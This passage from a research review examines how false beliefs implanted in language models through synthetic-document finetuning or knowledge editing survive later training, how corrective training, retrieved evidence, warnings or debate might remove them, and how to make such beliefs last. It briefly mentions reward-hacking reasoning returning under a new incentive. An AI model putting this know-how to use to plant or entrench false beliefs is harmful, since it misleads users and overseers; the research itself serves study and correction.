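Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a much more sudden loss, though it was mostly a failure to elicit the facts. Their dataset had 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people it had not seen before.

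Within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. The model had taken 80,000 steps to learn those facts, so it would be surprising if 150 steps had erased them.

To check, the researchers took versions of the model from every point in training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. This retraining could not have restored facts about the other half if they had been lost. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the version from the end of the stage. About 4% of the facts had therefore become unavailable, whereas ordinary questioning had suggested a loss of 80% or more.

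Zheng and colleagues argue that the first 150 steps undo task alignment, their term for the link between questions and stored facts. They found that the weight changes in those steps lay in nearly the same space as the changes made when the model first learned to answer questions. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers, which process the input first.

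This suggested keeping the lowest layers fixed, or "frozen", during the new training. Freezing them raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new people stayed above 99%. Four established methods for reducing forgetting reached at most 23% on the original people when accuracy on the new people was that high. Freezing does not always help, though. In a separate test, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B ten successive batches of new facts. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing three lowered it to 56%, probably because the model needed those layers to learn the new facts.

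For an implanted belief, the recovery test is more useful than the remedy. Researchers could implant several false claims, run the unrelated training, retrain the model on questions about some of the claims and test whether the others return. In the reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues, reasoning that had almost vanished after supervised training came back under a new incentive, which gives some reason to expect that implanted claims would recover too.

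### Edited facts

Knowledge editing is another way to give a model a false fact. An editing method calculates a change to selected weights that makes the model complete one statement differently. It needs only one or a few examples, while SDF needs thousands of documents. Two studies from 2025 test whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. In one example, they made it attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple instead of Microsoft. They then trained the edited model on web text from which they had removed anything containing the statement's key words. The probability of "Apple" fell as follows.

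| Passes through the web text | Probability of "Apple" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | Apple |
| 0.4 | 29.7% | Apple |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | Intel |
| 1.2 | 4.9% | Intel |
| 2.0 | Not in the top three | Intel |

The answer "Microsoft" didn't return. Across the 50 facts, the probability of the edited answer likewise fell quickly and then levelled off, and the model mostly moved to another answer of the same kind. A study that scores only the false answer against the true one could miss this, because a model can lose an implanted belief without returning to the true answer.

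The edited facts faded during fine-tuning even though the model had been highly confident in them. Just after editing, it assigned the false answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for a set of facts it knew from pretraining, yet it retained the pretrained facts much better. A belief rate near 100% straight after implantation may therefore be a poor predictor of how long the belief will last.

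How well edits survived depended on the editing method and the later data. Wen and Zhang tested four kinds of later training: web text, short factual statements, film-review classification and instruction tuning. ROME, which rewrites part of a single layer, and MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several layers, kept the fewest edits after every kind except the factual statements. Those statements had the same form as the edits, and ROME kept the most edits after training on them. Edits made by MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate them, lasted as well as pretrained facts except after the factual statements.

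Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. In the results below, they made 100 edits and then trained the models on commonsense reasoning questions. AlphaEdit is an editing method designed to avoid disturbing a model's other knowledge.

| Model | Editing method | Edits working at first | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
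|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

So the same later training can leave edits almost untouched in one model and destroy most of them in another. The scores around 20% may mean that none of the edits survived, since an unedited Llama 2 scored 20% on the study's other set of edits. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores its changes in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where later training can freely overwrite them.

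Edits were also more fragile when more of them were made. With MEMIT on GPT-J, LoRA training lowered the score by 10 points after 100 edits and by 30 points after 10,000. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of edits but not the length of the later training, so the decline of "Apple" and the corresponding averages are better evidence of how quickly edits fade.

The two studies had different results on whether freezing the edited layers helps. Edits in the first layer of GPT-2 XL survived as well as pretrained facts when Wen and Zhang trained only the layers above the 40th of 48. But when Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, the edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%. Distance may explain the difference, since Wen and Zhang also found that edits survived better when the trained layers were further from the edited one, and the unedited layers in Llama 2 included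 some close to the edited ones.

### Reinforcement learning and distance from the starting model

How much a model forgets depends on the kind of later training as well as its subject. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either supervised training or RL for each task. They measured forgetting by the model's scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Those scores hardly changed as the model improved on the new task with RL, but they fell substantially with supervised training, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

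The proposed explanation is that RL changes the model's outputs less. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum runs over possible outputs y. It grows when the trained model gives a low probability to outputs that the starting model often produced. Suppose a question has two correct wordings, and the starting model uses the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. RL rewards both equally, so the proportions can stay the same, which would keep the divergence at 0. If the supervised examples all use the second wording and the model comes to use it 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5, although the model is no more accurate than with RL.

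This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task, regardless of training method, and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. That weakens an explanation Cheng and colleagues offer for the loss of edits, which is that fine-tuning shifts the activations far more than editing does.

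Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on which outputs a model trains on than on whether it is trained with RL. In the toy task, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. RL seems to cause less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own outputs, which are already likely under its current weights.

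*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than supervised training, but it gives weaker support to the explanation. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism linking a shift on the new task to the loss of old knowledge.

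These studies tested broad abilities rather than single facts, let alone recently implanted ones. If their result applies to an implanted belief, the starting model in the formula is the one that already holds the belief, so RL on mathematics should leave the model closer to that state than supervised training would. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that milder effects of documents survived RL more often than they survived supervised training.

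### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts training to a small correction, so it should probably do less damage than changing every weight. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found this when training on code. After 20 billion tokens, models scored 0.617 on tests of their earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the scores were nearly equal at the same LoRA rank of 256 (0.616 and 0.613). Higher ranks, which give the correction more freedom, led to more forgetting.

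As that title indicates, LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and found that LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. LoRA forgot more at some settings of the learning rate and of alpha, the factor that scales the correction. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's word choices less during instruction tuning, which is consistent with the idea that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from where it started.

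The editing results show that this does not always hold for individual facts. In Llama 2, full fine-tuning removed far more edits than LoRA did. In GPT-J, LoRA removed 10 to 15 points' worth of edits, while full fine-tuning removed almost none.

### Replaying old data

The most direct way to slow the loss is replay, mixing some of the old training data into the new. Each replayed example produces a gradient that raises the probability of the old fact again, which counteracts harmful drift. In Chang and colleagues' account, each new encounter with a fact adds to whatever remains of the earlier gain, so gains accumulate only if the fact reappears before the previous gain is completely lost.

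Zheng and colleagues tested replay on their invented people. When they kept 20% of the old question data, accuracy on the original people was 77% after the new training, compared with 11% without replay and 44% with the best freezing method. Keeping 50% raised it only to 81%. Accuracy still collapsed at first with replay, but the model relearned how to answer the old questions as training went on.

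A developer who wants an implanted belief to last could replay the synthetic documents during later training. The model would then still be learning the belief, so an experiment that includes replay can't show how durable the belief is without further training on those documents.

### What carries over to beliefs implanted with documents

A brief search found no published test that implanted a false belief with synthetic documents and then trained the model only on unrelated data. The animal-welfare experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* comes close, since its model still treated the documents' invented organisations as real after post-training on other subjects. But those organisations contradicted little that the model had learned before. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing unrelated text into the training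 data for several false facts, including the cake claim, weakened the traces of the implanted subject in the model's activations. The unrelated text came during implantation, however, so the result doesn't measure forgetting.

Some of the related findings probably apply to implanted beliefs. The invented passages, invented people and edited facts all faded fastest early on, across different models and measures, so an experiment on implanted beliefs should test the model after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and not just at the end. Replay will probably also work, because the argument for it doesn't depend on how the model first learned the fact.

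The decay rates Chang and colleagues measured probably overstate how quickly implanted beliefs fade. Their model saw each invented passage at most ten times, while the usual synthetic document finetuning (SDF) recipe uses about 40,000 documents on one claim.

The editing studies may also overstate how fast implanted facts fade. Wen and Zhang suggest that edits fade because they are confined to a few layers and based on a single phrasing, whereas a model learns pretrained facts from many different expressions. Synthetic documents are closer to pretraining because they also express a fact in many ways. Slocum and colleagues found that how credible the documents' sources seemed made little difference to implantation, which suggests that the belief depends more on consistent repetition than on trust in a source.

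Other differences could make implanted beliefs less durable than these results imply. Unlike claims about the government of Mars, the claim about baking at 450°F contradicts many recipes in a model's training data. If unrelated training weakens the implanted belief but not that older knowledge, the true answer could become the most likely one again, even though "Microsoft" did not. This would be most likely for egregious claims, and it could happen even if the later data contained no correct recipes.

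Later training may overwrite an implanted belief more easily if it continues to adjust the same small LoRA matrices that hold the belief than if the developer freezes them and trains a new set. None of these studies compares the two.

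## Can training on true documents remove an implanted false belief?

Unrelated training weakens an implanted belief only by accident. If a developer deliberately trains the cake model on enough documents in which cakes bake at 350°F, the model will presumably give that answer. Whether the correction lasts probably depends on what has happened to the 450°F claim inside the model, which is harder to know.

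### Erasing, outweighing or confining the false belief

Corrective training might erase the association between cakes and 450°F, leaving the model much like one that never saw the false documents. It might leave that association in place but build a stronger one with 350°F, so that the model usually gives the true answer. Or the model might give the true answer only in some contexts, such as direct questions, and still use 450°F when it writes software for an oven.

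A direct question about cakes would get the same correct answer in all of these cases. To test whether the correction works only in certain contexts, researchers could use indirect tasks like the oven software. They could also ask in other languages, because Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs implanted with English documents carried over fully to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Researchers could also give the corrected model the tag that opens every false document in Slocum and colleagues' method and have it write the rest of the document. If the oven in that document is at 450°F, the correction doesn't work in that context.

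Telling erasure from outweighing takes more training. Researchers would show some of the old false documents again, both to the corrected model and to a control that had received the true documents but never the false ones. They would then count how many false documents each model needs before it gives the false answer half the time:

savings = 1 − n_corrected / n_control

If the control needs 5,000 documents and the corrected model needs 250, the savings are 95%, which means most of what the model learned the first time was still there. Savings near zero would suggest that the correction had erased the belief.

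Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to measuring relearning speed because there is usually no reliable baseline for how fast a model that never had the information would learn it. SDF experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can build the control themselves.

Deeb and Roger also give a stricter definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model that has learned the answer, and U(θ) the weights after the attempt to remove it. The information is gone only if

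I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For the cake claim, researchers could implant 450°F in some models and 475°F in others, then correct them all with the same true documents. If brief retraining on other false claims made each model return to its own old number, the correction would not have erased the belief.

### What it costs to implant a belief, and to remove one

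A brief search found no published study in which researchers implanted a false belief in a model with synthetic documents, then trained the model on true documents and reported how many tokens each step needed.

The figures for implanting a belief at least give a sense of scale. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically emerged at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the models showed strong belief in subtle claims and claims about events before their knowledge cutoff, on both open questions and two-option multiple choice.

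Repeating documents could partly replace adding new ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, they could use far fewer distinct documents for the more plausible claims without weakening the belief. For one egregious claim, however, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the belief rate on open questions from 80% to 50%.

Researchers could test removal with the same quantities, starting with a model trained on 40,000 false documents and testing it after 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 true ones.

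### True and false statements in the same training data

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied a related case in which a model is trained on true and false versions of a fact during the same round of training. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France or the tiger as the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and used only these statements to continue pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They varied the share of false statements from 10% to 100%.

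The last column below shows the 3-billion-parameter model's raw score for the first token of the true answer minus its raw score for the first token of the false one, averaged over the 52 questions. A negative number means the false answer's first token scored higher on average.

| Share of false statements | False answers, all model sizes | True score minus false score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
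| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about −7.3 |

Typically 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models therefore gave the true answer only about a third to a half of the time, even though pretraining had also taught them the truth. This suggests that one true document for each false one might not be enough to correct a belief. But corrective training comes after the false documents, and the latest training usually has more influence, so the same number of true documents could probably do more there than in a mixed corpus.

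The models' preferences usually changed abruptly after a long period of stability. When all the statements were false, preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. That is about a million tokens, or 20,000 per fact, at the 1,024 tokens per step given in the paper's training settings. (The main text gives a total of 100,000 tokens, which doesn't fit those settings.) This is far less training data than SDF needs, though the models were smaller and the statements shorter. If corrections also take effect abruptly, a test after a few hundred true documents could show no progress shortly before the belief changes.

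Churina and colleagues also looked for the true answer inside models that now gave the false one. They applied the model's final readout step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer favoured. On the question about the fastest animal, the model favoured the cheetah through about the first 27 of its 36 layers, then switched to the tiger. That pattern didn't hold in general, since the average preference across all the questions was close to zero in the middle layers.

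They then replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from a clean version of the model. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and it helped less when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. Because the correct information came from the clean model, the result shows only that the later layers could still turn a correct signal into a correct answer. The model might no longer have been able to produce that signal itself.

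A workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* listed whether clean data can reverse the changes as something to measure, and described ways of reversing them as still under investigation. That measurement would come much closer to showing whether training on true documents can remove an implanted false belief.

### Does the true fact survive underneath?

Corrective training should be easier if the model still stores the true fact and only needs to start using it again. Research on knowledge editing suggests that edited models often do still store it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces a method for learning a prompt that recovers facts a model stored before it was edited. Across three models and five editing methods, the prompt recovered 80% of the edited facts held out when learning it, without changing the edited weights. The same technique raised factual recall in unedited models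 by 54% in relative terms, so some of its success may come from generally better recall. Still, a prompt is unlikely to have recovered so many facts if the edits had erased them.

Other methods undo the edit in the weights. One Mask, a 2026 method, learns a single pattern of edited weights to switch off and applies it to many facts. Its recovery rate works out at about 73% in the same comparison. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) splits each edited weight matrix into components ordered by size and removes the largest, which tend to contain the edit. After one edit, Qwen2.5-7B gave French as the mother tongue of the actress Go Hyeon-jeong, and removing 33 components restored the correct answer, Korean. The method works better on smaller models. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to reverse chosen edits and leave the others in place.

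None of these methods teaches the model the true answer, so the answer must come from what it learned before the edit. SDF may be harder to undo because it spreads the claim over many contexts and usually over many weights. However, Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, could implant a strong belief after ten passes through the documents. A change that simple might be simple to reverse, but they didn't test this.

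Deeb and Roger's experiments concern facts that a model learned in pretraining and that researchers then tried to remove. They used sets of facts that a model couldn't guess from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After running a removal method on all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. As in Zheng and colleagues' recovery test, any correct answers must come from information still in the weights. Deeb and Roger measured the result by

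recovery rate = (accuracy of the model after removal and retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. One of the three methods was to train the model on wrong answers, which resembles implanting a false belief. But this method used every wrong option for each question, whereas SDF repeats one consistent falsehood. It also suppressed the true answers less than the other methods did. Even so, the result is further evidence that false training text tends to hide pretrained knowledge but leave most of it in the weights.

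Training on true documents might erase an implanted belief rather than merely hide it. Deeb and Roger also tested randomly generated birth years that a model had learned through fine-tuning, and their results suggest that such facts are removed more thoroughly than pretrained ones. An implanted belief is learned through fine-tuning too, so it may be easier to erase than the true fact it replaced.

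The same design would suit implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B for their work on probes. Researchers could correct all 20, retrain the model on the false documents for 16 and see whether belief in the other 4 returned. Retraining on falsehoods might make a model more likely to assert falsehoods in general, so researchers would also need to give the same retraining to a control model that had never seen documents about those 4.

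### Elasticity, the pull back towards pretraining

A few true documents might be enough to remove an implanted belief if models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and gives a theoretical argument for it.

The argument relies on the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A token that a model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits the dataset takes to encode. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them together with limited capacity. The total number of bits is smallest when the model uses most of that capacity for the largest dataset.

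Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and D₂ a small one, such as the examples that teach a model to be safe. A little new data, D₃, then arrives. Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each of the first two datasets, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". As the model trains on new data, its fit to the small dataset worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the large one. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

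With ten trillion tokens of pretraining text and 20 million tokens of synthetic documents, k would be 500,000. The theory isn't exact enough to support a literal reading of that number, which would mean that almost any further training destroys an implanted belief. It assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about the statistical shape of the data as the theory's main limitation. Dataset size is also a poor measure of support for a single fact, because very little of the pretraining text is about oven temperatures.

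Their experiments tested behaviour. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage lost the trained behaviour faster at first. Their decline then slowed, but they still ended up worse. This pattern was stronger in models that were larger or had more pretraining. But the later examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, which could explain much of the reversal without any pull towards pretraining. Training on neutral data would have tested that pull more cleanly.

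In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on text written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on text written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later version trained on the earlier version's text, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. They take this as evidence that a model goes back to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward to a later one. The loss may also have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

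If elasticity applies to facts, the number of true documents needed to correct a false belief should depend on the class of claim. Pretraining already contradicts an egregious claim, so relatively few true documents might be enough. For an after-cutoff claim, the model has no earlier knowledge to return to, so the correction has to come entirely from the true documents. *Shallow Beliefs* is loosely consistent with this. It found that synthetic documents steer a model more predictably when they add new associations than when they override existing ones, though that finding was about attitudes to reward hacking.

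In Wen and Zhang's work on edited facts, by contrast, when the model lost a false answer, it usually replaced it with another false one. A correction therefore probably needs to supply the true answer.

### When a correction teaches the false claim

Training a model on documents that quote a false belief and explain that it is wrong can backfire. The model learns to predict every token of a document, so training on a fact-check that contains the sentence "Professional bakers set the oven to 450°F" makes it more likely to produce that sentence. The model could learn to produce the sentence only after a warning, but it may just as well learn to produce it without one.

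Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested this in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They invented six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that treated each claim as true. They then added several sentences at the start and end of every document to warn that the story was false. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents and tested it with 50 questions of four types.

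Training on documents with warnings raised average belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without warnings, it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings made almost no difference. Belief reached a similar level even when warnings surrounded every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings well enough.

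Mayne and colleagues also tried labelling the claims as fiction or as having a 3% probability of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, average belief still rose from 12% to above 97% with every such label they tested.

Two changes to the wording helped. Belief fell to 39.9% when the added text also said what really happened, such as which sprinter won. When new documents denied the claim within the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. With this kind of denial, the false statement never appears as a complete sentence for the model to learn.

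The 7% came from a claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. After training on documents that said he was not, the model's answers to open questions matched the documents, but it still filled in "dentist" when given a sentence with a gap. The documents had repeatedly put his name next to the word. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training loss, so that the model was no longer trained to predict them, belief fell to 1.6%.

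A correction that holds in conversation can fail once training on it stops. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents that claimed Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, again with repeated warnings. At the same time, they trained it on answers to 150 questions in which an assistant denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model denied the claim in conversation and still learned to predict the documents as well as it would have without those answers, so denying the claim was compatible with learning the documents. But when the researchers dropped the answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

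In an unpublished run that one of the team described from memory, half the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief ended near 0% for the more egregious claims. Corrections seem to have worked better here than in the equal mix in *Layer of Truth*, perhaps because the egregious claims were less plausible to begin with. All of these models started out without the false belief, so the results don't show how many documents it takes to remove one.

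### Disclaimers and pretence

*Negation Neglect* built on an earlier finding by Slocum and colleagues, who had put disclaimers at the top of every synthetic document. The short version was a single sentence warning that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified its untrue parts. Both weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. A more conspicuous label, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy.

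Disclaimers in synthetic conversations had the same limited effect, whether they came in the user's question or the assistant's reply. The researchers did prevent the belief by putting the false universe context in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and training the model on replies that went along with it. The prompt labelled the context as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model did not hold the belief, even for plausible claims. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief only in egregious claims and weakened it on the hardest test.

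Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend makes the model learn a kind of role-play, separate from how it normally answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model could predict the replies from the system prompt, which already contained the false account, so training did little to store the claim in its weights. A short unpublished experiment by Mayne and colleagues supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss and used whole documents as the assistant's replies. The model didn't take up the belief at all, although nobody had told it to pretend.

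### What this implies for a corrective corpus

No one seems to have tested training a model with an implanted belief on a corrective corpus, so the recommendations below are inferences from these experiments.

The developer should probably start with a universe context for the true account that is as detailed as the false one. The cake documents made false claims about the butter, vinegar, boiling water and vanilla as well as the temperature, so correcting only the temperature might leave the other false beliefs in place. The documents should also vary widely, because variety made the implanted belief carry over to indirect tasks and would probably do the same for its replacement. Technical language may help too. When Slocum and colleagues replaced it with everyday wording, belief weakened on some tests, especially the side-by-side comparison of the two accounts.

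Most of the documents should treat 350°F as normal and never mention 450°F. If some have to address the false claim, perhaps so that the model can correct a user who repeats it, they should deny it in the same sentence that states it and immediately give the right temperature. The developer could also leave the false number out of the training loss. The worst option would be to reuse the original 40,000 documents with warnings attached, because this would probably strengthen the belief in a model that already holds it, or at least keep it from fading.

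Some false claims have no obvious true replacement. Documents that only deny that Brennan Holloway is a dentist don't give the model another occupation for him, and they still pair his name with dentistry. Documents that state his actual occupation would probably work better, if he has one.

Conversations could supplement the documents, but their prompts shouldn't contain the correct answer. A model that can copy 350°F from a user's message may learn little about cakes, just as the models in the pretence experiments learned little about the false claims. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations matched documents at implanting beliefs only when the model trained on both the user's words and the assistant's.

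The number of true documents needed is the hardest part to settle in advance. Elasticity suggests starting with a few hundred for an egregious claim, while a claim about events after the model's training cutoff may need thousands, as implanting it did. Because beliefs can change abruptly, the developer should test the model often and keep training for some time after it first answers correctly. It would also be sensible to hold back a few hundred of the false documents and train a copy of the corrected model on them, to see how quickly the belief returns.

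## Do contradicting documents, retrieved evidence or arguments overturn an implanted belief?

When a model is in use, its context may include true information that contradicts an implanted belief, such as a cake recipe that a user pastes in or a search tool returns. Researchers call this conflict between the context and what the model's weights encode a knowledge conflict, and they had studied it for years before anyone tested it on beliefs implanted with synthetic documents.

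### How models weigh their weights against their context

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. A model relying on the passage would have given the new name, but the question-answering models of the time often gave the original, which they must have learned in training.

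Later chat models more readily followed the text they were given. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model a question to get its answer from memory, then gave it a coherent passage arguing for a different answer. The models were highly receptive to such passages. But when given evidence for both answers, they tended to favour the evidence that agreed with their memory.

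*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, would keep a correct answer when retrieved text contradicted it. The researchers used more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the retrieved text by varying amounts. The models gave up a correct answer for the altered one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered value was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their original answer.

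Those models are now several generations old. More recently, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested the small open model Qwen3-8B by putting false statements, labelled as facts, in the system prompt. The unmodified model went along with them in 30% of its answers, but in most of those it cited the prompt as its source. It asserted the false statement as its own knowledge in only 8%.

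### An illustration in log-odds

Bayes' rule puts the model's confidence and the document's credibility on a single scale. Let A be the answer in the model's weights and B the answer in a document d. Then

log [P(B|d) / P(A|d)] = log [P(B) / P(A)] + log [P(d|B) / P(d|A)]

The first term on the right is the model's preference for B before it reads the document, which is negative if the model favours A. The second term is the weight of the document, which depends on how much more likely such a document would be if B were true than if A were.

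The example below uses invented numbers and natural logarithms. It assumes that a short recipe giving a certain temperature is 19 times as likely to exist if that temperature is right as if it is wrong, and that a long account with reasons and sources is 200 times as likely.

| Belief in the weights | Document | Starting log-odds for the document's answer | Weight of the document | Final log-odds | Probability of the document's answer |
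|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F, held at 98% | Short recipe, 350°F | −3.89 | +2.94 | −0.95 | 28% |
| 450°F, held at 98% | Long account, 350°F | −3.89 | +5.30 | +1.41 | 80% |
| 450°F, held at 85% | Short recipe, 350°F | −1.73 | +2.94 | +1.21 | 77% |
| 450°F, held at 98% | Long account, 900°F | −11.49 | +5.30 | −6.19 | 0.2% |

The short recipe overturns only the weaker belief. The long account overturns the stronger one too, unless the account's claim is absurd. The last row assumes that the model gave 900°F a probability of one in 100,000 beforehand.

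Most tests suggest that models hold egregious claims less firmly after implantation, so weaker evidence should be enough to overturn them. But a language model doesn't calculate how far evidence should shift a belief, and the weight it gives a document may have little to do with how reliable the document is.

### Warnings that something is false

Slocum and colleagues challenged all 24 of their implanted claims in several ways. Nine claims were egregious, and the other three classes had five each. For comparison, they gave an unmodified model the same beliefs through its system prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude wrote for each claim.

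In one test, the system prompt included the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in models trained on synthetic documents, but substantially in models given the belief in a prompt.

One of the before-cutoff claims concerns an August 2022 vote in Kansas on removing abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it.

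The researchers also varied how much the warning revealed. They told the model only to scrutinise its knowledge, or added either that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief or that training had put the belief there. More information weakened the implanted beliefs a little further. Putting the warning in the user's message worked slightly better than in the system prompt.

None of these warnings identifies the false claim or gives new evidence against it. The model has to find the claim among everything it has learned, so surviving a warning isn't strong evidence that a belief would survive a correction. The comparison with prompted beliefs is more informative, because those models received the same warning and often returned to the truth. Their weights still encoded the truth, and the false claim was stated in the prompt.

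### Finding errors in a text

A more specific test asks the model to find errors in a text. The model first answered a question about the implanted claim. The researchers then told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked it to identify what was false and answer the question again.

This substantially reduced belief in egregious claims and had much less effect on the others. Models were somewhat better at finding the error when told that another model had written the text than when told it was their own.

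In the Kansas case, the model trained on documents made a muddled point about whether a court was still blocking the state's six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model could identify the inverse cube law as an error, even though it used that law to solve physics problems. The request may help with egregious claims because it narrows the search to a few sentences, which the model can check against the other physics it knows, whereas it knows much less that it could use to check a claim about a state referendum.

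### Debate with another model

In the debate test, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the implanted claim over four turns. It was instructed to point out contradictions the claim caused and to persuade the other model that the claim was false. Beliefs in most classes held up, though some egregious ones did not. The models often defended the claim with supporting details from the universe context. Models that were given the belief in a prompt often abandoned it.

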